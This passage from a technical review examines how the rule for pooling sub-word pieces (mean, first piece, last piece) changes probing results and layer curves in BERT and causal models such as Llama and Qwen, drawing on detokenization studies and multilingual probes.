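| Pair | Reference similarity | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit, related | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Unsplit, unrelated | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Split, related | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Split, unrelated | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Within each type, the cosine ranks the related pair first, so the correlation is 1. Ranking all four pairs together puts the unrelated split pair ahead of the related unsplit pair, and the correlation is exactly 0. The combined result suggests that the model encodes nothing about meaning, even though it orders the pairs within each type perfectly.

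The real effect is smaller but visible. For nouns with one sense, BERT's correlation with mean pooling is 0.38 over all pairs, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 within each of the three groups. Part of this drop is because the correlation over all pairs uses a single layer, while each group has its own best layer.

Ranking all pairs together, whether or not they contain split words, can change which rule seems best. In XLNet, the longest piece then matches or beats the mean for every kind of word, scoring 0.33 against 0.29 for verbs with several senses. Within the groups that contain split words, however, the mean always scores higher, so a researcher who relied on the overall scores would choose the rule that preserves less of the meaning. The longest piece probably does better in the mixed ranking because its similarities are easier to compare across groups. Like the vector of an unsplit word,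 it is a single hidden state.

Fixed thresholds have the same problem. If researchers count a cosine above 0.6 as a sign of related meaning, they will find more related words among those split into sub-words. This could also distort comparisons between languages, since the words of a language with more split words might appear more similar to each other.

The safest approach is to calculate results separately for pairs with zero, one and two split words. If a study needs a single ranking, Garí Soler and colleagues suggest subtracting an average to shift the scores into the same range. In the example, subtracting each type's average cosine raises the overall correlation from 0 to 0.8. The correction assumes that the pairs in each type are, on average, equally similar in meaning. That is true of SPLIT-SIM by design, but in ordinary data it could erase a real difference between types.

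### The same word in two sentences

Another test is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Garí Soler and colleagues used the Word-in-Context data set, which contains such sentence pairs labeled with the correct answers. They trained a classifier whose only input was the cosine between the vectors of the two occurrences, so it could learn little more than a threshold. They trained it only on pairs in which the tokenizer had split neither occurrence.

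With BERT and mean pooling, the classifier was right for 70 percent of the unsplit test pairs and 75 percent of those with two split occurrences. The second figure is misleading because 269 of those 366 pairs had the same meaning, so always answering "same" would have scored 73 percent. The classifier recognised only 18 of the 97 pairs with different meanings, because the threshold it had learned from unsplit words was too low for split ones. After Garí Soler and colleagues balanced the two answers, accuracy on split pairs fell to 57 percent. CharacterBERT scored 66 percent on the same pairs and 67 percent on unsplit ones.

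The choice of rule mattered less here. On the balanced pairs of split occurrences, the mean scored 57 percent and the longest piece 60 percent with BERT, 58 and 65 with ELECTRA, and 58 and 57 with XLNet. BERT and ELECTRA had only 194 such pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and most of these differences could be chance. The longest piece probably loses less in this test because both occurrences usually contain the same pieces, so the difference between them has to come from the context, which a single piece can also reflect.

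### Newer models

Most newer comparisons use larger models but test the rules less directly. *From Tokens to Thoughts* covers 1,049 items from psychology experiments of the 1970s, such as kinds of furniture and birds. It groups the items' vectors automatically and measures how well the groups match the human categories. An appendix compares the mean of an item's pieces with the first piece, the last piece and the mean of the whole sentence, in eight models with eight prompts each. Five of the models are causal, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

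The mean of the item's pieces gave the most consistent results across models and prompts. It is therefore a good default for a study that covers many models, but it may not be the best rule for each one. Some items also consist of several words, so the first piece may belong to a modifier and carry little information about the category. The grouping method, k-means, depends on the distances between vectors, so the sum and the mean are not interchangeable here as they are with cosine similarity.

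Li and Subramani found apparent evidence against averaging. They tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" by calculating *king* − *man* + *woman* and ranking the whole vocabulary by similarity to the result. In every model, the expected word ranked much higher when they used whole-word vectors than when they split the words and averaged the pieces. They conclude that such regularities are stored mainly in whole-word vectors.

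The test used only the lookup table, where the sub-word pieces have not yet exchanged any information. It is a good reason not to average at layer zero, but it gives little evidence about later layers.

*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) supports this reading. It answered factual questions by finding the candidate whose fastText vector was closest to that of the name in the question, averaging the vectors of the pieces when a name was split. This method got 16.4 percent of the answers right with a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces and 41.2 percent with a vocabulary of a million, which leaves far more names whole. Its accuracy fell as names had more pieces, while BERT, which can combine the pieces through attention, answered about equally well regardless of their number.

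*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result in favour of pooling. Khwaja and colleagues trained probes on two Llama-based models to distinguish opposite classes of drugs, such as central nervous system stimulants and depressants. Using vectors taken before the first layer, the probes were right 52 to 64 percent of the time on single pieces and 100 percent of the time on the sum of the pieces. They conclude that the meaning is spread across the pieces and already present in the lookup table.

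The design can't support that conclusion. Each class appears in the prompts as one fixed phrase, and Llama adds position information only inside its layers, so before the first layer the sum is identical in all 300 prompts for a class. The probe only has to separate two vectors, both of which it saw in training, and it would separate two nonsense phrases equally well. Single pieces do badly because the two phrases share some pieces, and no probe can identify which phrase a shared piece came from. A fairer test would use many different drug names per class and keep the names in the test set out of training.

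There is little evidence on how best to pool sub-words for classifiers trained to predict word meaning. The closest comparison is from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that attention did better than the mean in event detection, but they fine-tuned the model. With a frozen model, a researcher can start with the mean and test on development data whether attention does better.

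## Choosing a rule in models that read left to right

Most direct comparisons of pooling rules use bidirectional models, where the vector for any piece of a word can contain information from the whole word. In causal models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, only the last piece's vector can. This makes the first piece a poor choice for most purposes, but it doesn't show whether the last piece or the mean is better. Researchers now know much more about how causal models assemble words from pieces than about which rule gives a probe the highest accuracy.

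### What each rule can measure

Because a causal model's attention excludes later pieces, a piece's hidden state depends at every layer only on the text up to and including that piece. Compare *They picnicked by the pool* with *They picnic by the pool*, and suppose the tokenizer splits *picnic* into *pic* and *-nic*. The first piece and the text before it are the same in both sentences, so the hidden state of *pic* is also the same. A first-piece probe has to assign both verbs the same tense and must get one of them wrong. Let $c$ be the text up to and including the first piece, and $y$ the label. No first-piece probe can have an expected accuracy above

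$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\max_y P(y\mid c)\right]$$

which is the accuracy of always choosing the most probable label given that text. If 70 percent of the verbs that start with *pic* after *They* are in the past tense, the limit for those verbs is 70 percent.

In a causal model, first-piece accuracy measures how well the earlier context and the word's first piece predict the property. It can still be high, since a verb after *They have* is probably a past participle whatever its ending, and in Swahili *watoto* ("children") the first piece may be the plural prefix itself. But for a property that a language marks with endings, the first piece is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what the model encodes about the word.

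First-piece pooling can also cause a probe to make errors on unsplit words. If the tokenizer splits *walked* into *walk* and *-ed*, the first piece of the verb in *They walked* has the same hidden state as the whole verb in *They walk*, so the probe gets one vector with two different labels.

Agarwal's *PoolBench* includes an extreme version of this problem. One of its rules uses the vector of the marker at the start of a passage. In BERT, that vector can draw on the whole passage, but in a causal model it is the same for every passage.

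The mean includes the last piece's vector but reduces its influence. Suppose that *picnicked* and *picnicking* follow the same text and differ only in the last of three pieces. The first two pieces have the same vectors in both words because the model computes them before it reads the ending, so the means differ by only a third as much as the last pieces' vectors do. A probe can partly compensate with larger weights, but it has to apply the same weights to unsplit words, whose differences are not reduced by averaging.

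This doesn't prove that the last piece is better. The last piece can draw on the earlier ones, but the model may not pass on everything they contain, and later layers may overwrite what it did pass on. In that case, the earlier pieces could add useful information to the mean. Finding out how much the last piece contains requires experiments on detokenization, the process by which a model's early layers combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word.

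### Recovering the word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 represents real words differently from meaningless ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four pieces and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical word endings at the end. A simple classifier labelled each item by comparing its hidden state with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Using the last piece's hidden state, the classifier was near chance in the first layers and peaked at 89 percent accuracy at layer 13. Using the second-to-last piece's, tested on words of three or more pieces, it reached only 61 percent.

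Next, they tried to recover the word itself. They inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt that asked Llama 2 to repeat a word, and checked whether the model produced all the pieces of the original. Most words became recoverable after three to five layers, though some needed up to 15. The model did best with hidden states from layers 5 to 7, repeating 64 percent of the words correctly. It could not reproduce 22.6 percent of the words from any layer.

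The last piece may still be useful for the words that fail this test, because the test requires the exact spelling and a tense probe needs only the tense. But the last piece may not contain a complete representation of every word, and the failures may be concentrated in the rare words that a tokenizer is most likely to split.

Kaplan and colleagues also used these hidden states to add new words to Llama 2's vocabulary, which allows a rough comparison with averaging. On Arabic Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted the new entries 40.2 percent of the time when they came from last-piece hidden states, and 11.7 percent when they came from the mean of the pieces. The comparison is biased towards the last piece because the mean used vectors from the lookup table, before any attention. Mean pooling at a later layer could do much better.

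### Losing the identity of the pieces

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to identify the current piece and the pieces just before it. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy fell sharply only at the last pieces of split words. The pieces can be arbitrary. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces information about such pieces with a representation of the word.

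If they are right, this supports using the last piece to probe for properties of the whole word. It calls for more caution when probing for spelling or a particular prefix, because earlier pieces may retain details that are harder to read from the last one. The mean would include those details.

Some information about spelling remains, however. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used linear probes on the last piece to predict how many times each letter occurs in a string. In Qwen2.5, performance was low at the lookup table, rose steeply within two or three layers, and then stayed level or declined slightly until about layer 20. A probe may therefore still count a word's letters when it can no longer identify the pieces that contained them, although the two studies used different models.

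The loss of piece identity is also an unreliable sign that a model has assembled a word. Feucht and colleagues used this loss to search Wikipedia text for sequences that a model treats as units. Split words and multi-piece names made up 44.9 percent of the sequences they found with Llama 2, but only 5 percent with Llama 3. The method also missed most of the split words in the text.

### How the last piece becomes a word

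Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined the process in more detail, using English words that are normally a single piece. They ran each word through the model once whole and once artificially split. Near the end of the model, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the whole word and that of the split word's last piece. A high value means the model has reconstructed its usual representation of the word.

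For *advanced*, the result depends on where the word is split. With *ad* and *-vanced*, Llama 2 predicts almost the same next words as it does for the whole word, including *technology*. With *advance* and *-d*, it predicts *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. The second split fails even though it separates the verb from its ending, which looks more sensible to a linguist.

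After the failed split, last-piece pooling would give a probe a vector that mostly represents a stray *d*, while the mean would still include the vector for *advance*. Llama 2's tokenizer would leave *advanced* whole in ordinary text, so the example doesn't show how often this happens to words it does split. The failures do affect the model's behaviour. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next piece matched its prediction for the whole word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

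To find out which parts of the model make a run succeed, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching. They copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed run, let the failed run continue, and measured how far its final vector moved towards the successful word. Each layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from other pieces, and then a small neural network called an MLP transforms each piece's vector separately.

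In the first set of pairs, the two words in each pair shared their last piece. *Poor*, split into *po* and *-or*, succeeded with a similarity of 0.91, while *error*, split into *err* and *-or*, failed with 0.48. Since the last pieces are identical, any difference between their hidden states must come from the first pieces through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 at the last piece closed 53 percent of the gap between the failed and successful runs, more than copying any other single component. Busigin and Pinter number layers from zero, so layer 1 is Llama 2's second layer.

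The words in the second set shared their first piece. *Fo* and *-lder* succeeded as *folder*, while *fo* and *-od* failed as *food*. Copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, because attention brings in nearly the same information from *fo* in both runs. Copying the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53 percent. Attention therefore passes a signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece's own vector.

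Two controls support this explanation. When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output from an unrelated word, this closed only 8 percent of the gap. They also tried pairs of ordinary phrases, such as *the cat* and *a cat*, which don't require assembling a word. On a measure that applies to both, patching closed 6.2 percent of the gap for the phrases and 50.8 percent for the split words.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the MLPs were essential. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, the share of artificially split words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 percent. They describe the process as retrieving words from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because the representation improved gradually rather than in a sudden step as they scaled the layer 1 MLP's output up from zero.

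The disagreement matters for rare words. If a model retrieves stored words, the last piece of a word that isn't stored may never represent the whole word, whereas a model that composes words from their pieces could also represent unfamiliar ones. Busigin and Pinter's experiments can't settle this because every word they used already has an entry in the model's vocabulary.

### Longer words and other models

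In longer words, the middle pieces help pass information along. Busigin and Pinter replaced the middle pieces' hidden states in successful runs with those from failed runs that had the same middle pieces. This reduced the similarity at the last piece by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and pieces further along the word mattered in later layers.

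Attention and the MLP played the same respective roles in all twelve causal models tested, but the number of layers involved varied. The table shows the first layer, counting from zero, at which copying the last piece's full hidden state closed at least 80 percent of the gap.

| Model | Position method | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
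| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The models represent word order differently. Some add a learned vector for each position in the text, while those with rotary encoding or ALiBi build the distance between pieces into attention. Busigin and Pinter suggest that direct access to distance makes it easier for a model to attend to the previous piece, but they haven't tested this. Whatever the cause, a last-piece vector from layer 5 is much more likely to represent the whole word in Llama 2 than in GPT-2 XL. This difference can also affect layer curves.

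GPT-2's first layer already favours pieces that belong together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* by examining the model's weights, without running any text through it. In two of the twelve first-layer attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, the piece that scored highest as a predecessor of *iens* was *sap*, as in *sapiens*. Since they didn't split any words artificially, this preference can't be a side effect of unusual input. They also found that the first layer gives more weight to nearby pieces, whatever those pieces are.

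### From detokenization to a pooling rule

These experiments make the last piece a sensible choice, but they don't show that it gives better probing results than the mean, because none of them included the same grammatical probe trained on both. Busigin and Pinter's patching results also cover only English words with a single-piece form, because they needed the whole-word vector for comparison. The results therefore leave out the words that matter most for pooling, which have no single-piece form.

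Busigin and Pinter predicted failures from the early layers. They averaged the last-piece vectors of successful splits and of failed ones, then scored each new split by where its last-piece vector fell along the line between the two averages. For Llama 2, the scores had an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. A researcher might use the same method to flag words with unreliable last pieces, but would first have to check that it works for naturally split words.

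Another difficulty is that a causal model also uses the last piece to predict what comes next. Kaplan and colleagues found that words became harder to recover in later layers, and suggested that the hidden state shifts from representing the current word to the prediction. Busigin and Pinter avoided the final layer for a similar reason. Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because the model also uses the earlier pieces for prediction, often of the next piece in the same word. Taking vectors from several layers is safer than using the final one alone.

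Li and Subramani used the last piece for all their models, including the bidirectional ones, citing Kaplan and colleagues. They could predict inflection from it at nearly every layer, but they didn't test another rule. Their limitations section calls the last piece a natural assumption for causal models that may not be optimal for all of them. It also suggests that attention patterns could help build better word vectors. Hou and colleagues adopted the same rule for similar reasons. Both studies show that a last-piece probe can work, but neither is independent evidence that it works better than the mean.

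### When adding the pieces works

Experiments by Peng and colleagues give some support to using the mean. Adding the vectors of separately processed pieces worked well in Gemma 2 and poorly in Llama 3. Falcon and Qwen2.5 were in between, as the sum matched the whole word well in the early layers but less well in later ones. Versions with and without instruction tuning showed nearly the same patterns, so the differences between models probably arise in the original training.

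Running both pieces together improved the match in every model, not only in Llama. This condition is closest to ordinary probing, but it is hard to interpret as evidence for addition because the second piece can draw on the first and may already represent the whole word. Peng and colleagues didn't test the second piece alone, so it isn't clear how much the first piece contributed to the sum.

The match was also better for words with internal structure, such as *prepared* and *hotpot*, than for roots such as *limit*. Adding *li* and *mit* combines two pieces that have little to do with the word's meaning, so the mean may suit inflected and compound words better than roots that the tokenizer has cut arbitrarily.

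A probe can work well on the sum of a word's pieces even when that sum is a poor geometric match for the whole-word vector. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish roots from other words, using either the whole-word vector or the sum of two pieces. With the sum, its F1 score was above 80 percent in all six models, including Llama, where the sum had matched the whole word poorly. These scores were close to the whole-word results and well above the random baseline of about 56. But the task is fairly easy, because an ending such as *-ed* can show that a word isn't a root. A probe for tense or case might lose more from using the sum.

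### Removing the restriction

Some researchers change the model so that earlier pieces can draw on later ones. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary Llama models with versions trained further with bidirectional attention. In one test, they used five-word sentences and trained probes to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is a living thing, from the vector of another. Probes on ordinary Llama had severe difficulty when the word supplying the vector came before the word with the property. First-piece pooling in ordinary Llama has the same limitation within a word, because the first piece's vector cannot draw on later pieces.

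Training Llama to fill in hidden pieces with bidirectional attention largely removed this difficulty but weakened the use of earlier context. Adding contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart, helped with context in both directions. The benefit depended on the task. For ratings of how concrete a word is, ordinary Llama already did about as well as BERT, and the extra training did not consistently improve its results.

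Feng and colleagues averaged the vectors of each word's pieces at the final layer in every model. In ordinary Llama, that average includes vectors computed before the model has read the whole word, while in the bidirectional versions every vector can reflect the whole word. Part of any improvement on split words could therefore come from better pooling rather than better use of the sentence. The effect is probably small in simple English sentences but could be much larger in a language with many split words.

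*LLM2Vec* (2024), which introduced the training method that Feng and colleagues used, tested models on part of speech, named entities and short phrases. With frozen vectors and a linear classifier, ordinary causal models already beat DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong bidirectional model. Training with bidirectional attention improved the results further, by about 4 to 5 percent for short phrases. The training is useful for building a tagger, but it changes the weights, so probing the new model doesn't show what the original one encoded.

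Feng and colleagues also mention feeding the text into the model twice, without changing the weights. In the second copy, even the first piece of a word comes after a complete copy of the sentence. This could make the first piece and the mean more informative, but researchers proposed the method for representing whole texts, and its effect on word-level pooling is unknown.

### The few direct comparisons

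Very few studies compare the last piece with the mean for word-level tasks in causal models, and the clearest ones concern meaning. In the word-similarity tests by Bommasani and colleagues, the mean did best with GPT-2, though few of the word pairs contained a split word. *From Tokens to Thoughts* reports that its results on categories hold under different pooling strategies. There seems to be no similar study of grammar, such as one that compares both rules on case, tense and part of speech with frozen causal models in several languages.

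The closest evidence on inflection is from Dang and colleagues, who found that the last piece beat the mean by about 7 points with mT5 and 6 with ByT5. Both models have encoders that read in both directions, so a causal attention mask can't explain the gap. In a causal model, there is another reason to expect the last piece to do better, but the model also uses that piece to predict the next word, which could reduce the advantage.

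Comparisons over whole texts are more common, but no rule consistently does better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that mean pooling raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), the last token generally did better in deep layers, while the mean made some information available earlier. These results may not carry over to words, because the last token of a long text has to summarise far more than the last piece of a three-piece word.

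Practice is mixed. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which compares model vectors with recordings of brain activity, sums the pieces of a split word for one data set and takes the last piece for another. The last piece is the better-supported starting point for probing grammar in a causal model, especially in languages that inflect with endings. The limited direct evidence on meaning favours the mean, and training a probe with each rule takes little compute once the hidden states are available.

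## How the rule changes conclusions about layers

A pooling rule can change how probe performance varies across layers because attention moves information between a word's pieces from layer to layer. For split words, performance at each layer therefore depends both on how the model represents the property and on how much of that information has reached the piece given to the probe.

### Movement that looks like computation

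At layer 0, a piece's vector contains only its vocabulary entry and its position. The Finnish words *talossa* and *talosta* differ only in case. Suppose a tokenizer splits both after *talo*. If the two words are in the same position, the layer-0 vector of *talo* is identical in both, so no first-piece probe can tell the cases apart. In a bidirectional model, attention can add information about the ending to the vector of *talo* from layer 1 onwards. First-piece accuracy then rises with depth, even though the ending already marked the case at layer 0.

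The accuracies in the next two tables are invented. In this example, the ending identifies the property at every layer, and attention gradually copies the information to the first piece:

| Invented accuracy (%) | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Last piece | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In the next example, neither piece identifies the property on its own. The model has to work it out from the rest of the sentence, and the result appears in both pieces at the same rate:

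| Invented accuracy (%) | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Last piece | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

A researcher who plots only the first piece gets the same curve both times, and could wrongly conclude that the model computes the property gradually even when the ending has the information from the start. Real curves probably combine the two patterns, since the first piece of a Finnish noun can also pick up case information from an adjective that agrees with the noun.

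The last piece has the same weakness when the information is at the start of the word. Information about the plural prefix of Swahili *watoto* may have to move to the last piece, and in most split words information about the stem has to do the same. In a causal model, the first piece never receives information from the ending, so its curve can rise only because of earlier text, but the last-piece curve can still rise because information has moved between pieces.

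### First and last pieces at every layer

Before comparing nine rules at layer 6, Ács and colleagues tested the first and last pieces at every layer of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The ratio of last-piece to first-piece accuracy is generally largest in the low layers and shrinks higher up. For Finnish noun case, it reaches about 8, but by layer 6 it is 2.7 with mBERT and 1.9 with XLM-RoBERTa. One would expect this decline if the first piece gradually receives information about the ending.

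The ratio makes the gap seem to close faster than it does. Because the last piece can't score above 100 percent, a ratio of 8 means that the first piece scored at most 12.5 percent, hardly more than the 8.3 percent expected from guessing among 12 cases. If the first piece did no worse than guessing, the gap at that layer was between 58 and 88 points. At layer 6, the gap is still 58 points with mBERT and 45 with XLM-RoBERTa, so at least half of it remains halfway through the model.

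The number of labels also limits the ratio. With two equally common labels, guessing scores 50 percent, so the ratio can hardly exceed 2, whereas with 12 labels it can reach 12. This explains part of the contrast between Finnish case and the other tasks.

For part of speech, the ratio is close to 1 at most layers in most languages. It is further from 1 at the low layers for Czech in mBERT, and for Chinese and Japanese in XLM-RoBERTa, where the first piece is usually an empty start mark. For named entities, the two pieces differ noticeably only in the first few layers, especially in Chinese and Korean.

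Korean part of speech is an exception, because using the first piece is worse at every layer in both models. Attention can carry information from the word's ending to the first piece, but the models never seem to move enough of it there. Probing a deeper layer therefore doesn't reliably make up for a poor pooling rule.

Ács and colleagues tested the other seven rules only at layer 6, so their ranking of the nine may not hold at layer 1 or layer 12. For example, the mean includes the ending's vector from layer 0 onwards, so its curve for Finnish case would probably start well above the first-piece curve.

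### A statistic that favours the middle

The accuracy-weighted average that led Ács and colleagues to choose layer 6 is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{12} i\,A_i}{\sum_{i=0}^{12} A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the probe's accuracy on the development data at layer $i$. Nearly any realistic curve gives a value in the region of 6. If accuracy changes in a straight line from $A_0$ to $A_{12}$, the formula simplifies to

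$$\bar{\ell} = 6 + \frac{7}{3}\cdot\frac{A_{12}-A_0}{A_{12}+A_0}$$

The table applies the calculation to several invented curves:

| Invented curve | Best layer | Weighted mean layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy at every layer | None | 6.0 |
| Steady rise from 0.5 to 1.0 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Steady fall from 1.0 to 0.5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Steady rise from 0.1 to 0.9 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 0.70 everywhere except 0.95 at layer 10 | 10 | 6.1 |

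With two equally common labels, a rise in accuracy from 0.5 to 1.0 goes from guessing to perfection, yet it moves the average by less than one layer. Guessing alone would achieve much of the accuracy at each layer, and this constant part pulls the average towards the middle. Subtracting the guessing rate first would move the average for the steady rise from 6.8 to 8.3, but the average for the isolated peak at layer 10 only from 6.1 to 6.4.

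Averages near 6 are therefore weak evidence of where accuracy peaks, and they can also hide the effect of the pooling rule. In the invented example where the ending has the information from the start, the average is 7.2 for the first-piece curve and 6.0 for the last-piece curve. The averages differ by only about one layer, although the full curves suggest opposite accounts of the model.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, call the same statistic the "center of mass" and rescale it so that the first layer is 0 and the last is 1. They trained probes on three causal models (Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1) to recognise relations between two words, such as synonyms or opposites. The center of mass was close to 0.5 for every relation in every model, which they take as evidence that most of the signal is in the middle layers.

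A flat curve also gives 0.5, and Diera and Scherp's curves are fairly flat. Accuracy at the best layer is only 2 to 9 percentage points higher than the average over all layers. For synonyms in Llama 3.1, it is 74 percent at the best layer and 72 percent on average. These numbers fit a diffuse signal better than one concentrated in the middle layers. Diera and Scherp also describe the signal as diffuse and report wide uncertainty about the peak layers.

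They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a short prompt containing both words, and reported no other pooling rule. In a causal model, the vectors of tokens before the second word can't reflect how the two words are related, but the average includes them. A probe on the second word's last token could therefore give a different curve.

### Best layers that move

For word similarity, Garí Soler and colleagues tested three pooling rules at every layer, so their results show directly whether the best layer depends on the rule. These are the layers with the highest correlation over all word pairs, with and without split words:

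| Words | BERT mean | BERT longest | ELECTRA mean | ELECTRA longest | XLNet mean | XLNet longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Verbs, one sense | 11 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Nouns, several senses | 10 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Verbs, several senses | 10 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Replacing the mean with the longest piece moves BERT's best layer one or two layers later. In XLNet, it moves the best layer three to six layers earlier for three of the four kinds of word. A researcher using the mean would place the meaning of single-sense nouns near the top of XLNet, while one using the longest piece would place it in the lower third.

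The exact layer numbers are somewhat uncertain because the table gives only the highest point of each curve, and a neighbouring layer could be almost as good. For single-sense nouns in XLNet, the two best correlations are 0.41 and 0.42. The pairs also include both split and unsplit words, whose cosine similarities are in different ranges, so a layer may score best partly because those ranges overlap most there.

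Even with a single rule, split and unsplit words usually have different best layers. With mean pooling in BERT, pairs containing split words start with lower correlations than unsplit pairs, except among nouns with several senses. Their correlations then improve faster across layers, while those for unsplit pairs stay more stable. Garí Soler and colleagues suggest that pieces need more context because each one can belong to many words. CharacterBERT, which has no sub-word pieces, gives much more stable results across layers, which supports this explanation.

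When accuracy is plotted by layer for all words together, the shape of the curve can change with the split rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that accuracy on unsplit words falls from 90 percent at layer 2 to 86 percent at layer 8, while accuracy on split words rises from 70 to 80 percent. With mBERT's split rate for English, overall accuracy falls from 87.1 to 85.1 percent. With its split rate for Finnish, overall accuracy rises from 76.5 to 82.0 percent. A researcher might conclude that the model processes Finnish later than English, when the only difference is the share of words that the tokenizer splits.

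### Curves based only on the last piece

Li and Subramani draw the broadest conclusions about layers in recent models, and all their curves use each word's last sub-word piece. They trained probes to predict a word's inflection and its dictionary form. They conclude that inflection is easy to predict at every layer, while the dictionary form is easiest to predict in early layers and becomes harder in later ones. In the smaller English BERT, a linear probe's accuracy for inflection is 93.4 percent at layer 0, 97.7 percent halfway through and 95.1 percent at the last layer. Its accuracy for the dictionary form falls from 85.8 percent at layer 0 to 50.7 percent at the last layer.

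A different pooling rule could hardly overturn these BERT results. By the paper's count, BERT's tokenizer splits only 6.95 percent of the English words, so if accuracy on unsplit words stayed the same, a different rule could change the score at any layer by at most 7 points. Accuracy on word identity would still fall by at least 21 points, and accuracy on inflection would stay above 86 percent at every layer. A different rule could change the small rise and fall in the inflection curve, but only if it did much better or worse on split words at some layers than at others.

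The results for other languages are more likely to change with the pooling rule. The table shows linear-probe accuracy for word identity in Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual model, and in the Goldfish models, which are small and each trained on one language. The percentages in the column headings are layer depths.

| Language | Qwen 0% | Qwen 25% | Qwen 50% | Qwen 100% | Goldfish 0% | Goldfish 25% | Goldfish 50% | Goldfish 100% |
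|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 92.6 | 85.9 | 75.5 | 65.2 |
| Chinese | 88.3 | 98.3 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 75.1 |
| French | 54.1 | 94.3 | 80.1 | 71.4 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| German | 48.0 | 94.2 | 81.1 | 65.1 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 70.7 | 56.9 |
| Russian | 31.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 69.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 75.8 | 63.1 |
| Turkish | 53.1 | 97.4 | 87.8 | 77.7 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 61.4 |

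In Qwen, word-identity accuracy doesn't start high in most of these languages. For Russian, it triples over the first quarter of the model and then declines, probably because many Russian words share the same last piece, so that piece's layer-0 vector can't identify the word. Attention then brings in information from the earlier pieces. A Goldfish model's accuracy starts high and falls. Its whole vocabulary serves one language, so its tokenizer probably leaves more words intact.

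Li and Subramani don't report split rates for these languages, so this explanation is an inference, but their control task supports it. A probe can learn the task's random labels only if the vectors help identify the words. For Russian inflection in Qwen, control accuracy rises from 33.3 percent at layer 0 to 47.3 percent a quarter of the way through the model, then falls to 30.6 percent at the midpoint. In the Russian Goldfish model, it falls from 42.7 to 38.4 to 31.2 percent over the same three points.

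Probe accuracy on inflection also rises across layers in some models. In Qwen, it rises over the first quarter of the layers from 74.4 to 94.9 percent in German and from 85.0 to 97.7 percent in Russian. The German and Russian Goldfish models gain only 3.5 and 2.0 points. A German ending such as *-en* has several grammatical functions, so identifying the right one may require information from the stem or the rest of the sentence.

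Li and Subramani argue that their conclusions are robust because the patterns are consistent across models with different tokenizers. But the Russian scores for word identity at layer 0 differ widely, at 31.5 and 89.6 percent. Consistency across tokenizers also wouldn't test the pooling rule, because every curve uses the last piece. Mean pooling would include the stem in the layer-0 vector, so the early rise in Qwen would probably be much smaller.

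The later decline is more likely to remain under a different rule, because it also appears in BERT, whose tokenizer splits few words. Its size could still change in causal models. At the earlier pieces of a word, these models often predict another piece of the same word, so those pieces may preserve clues to the word's identity that the last piece loses.

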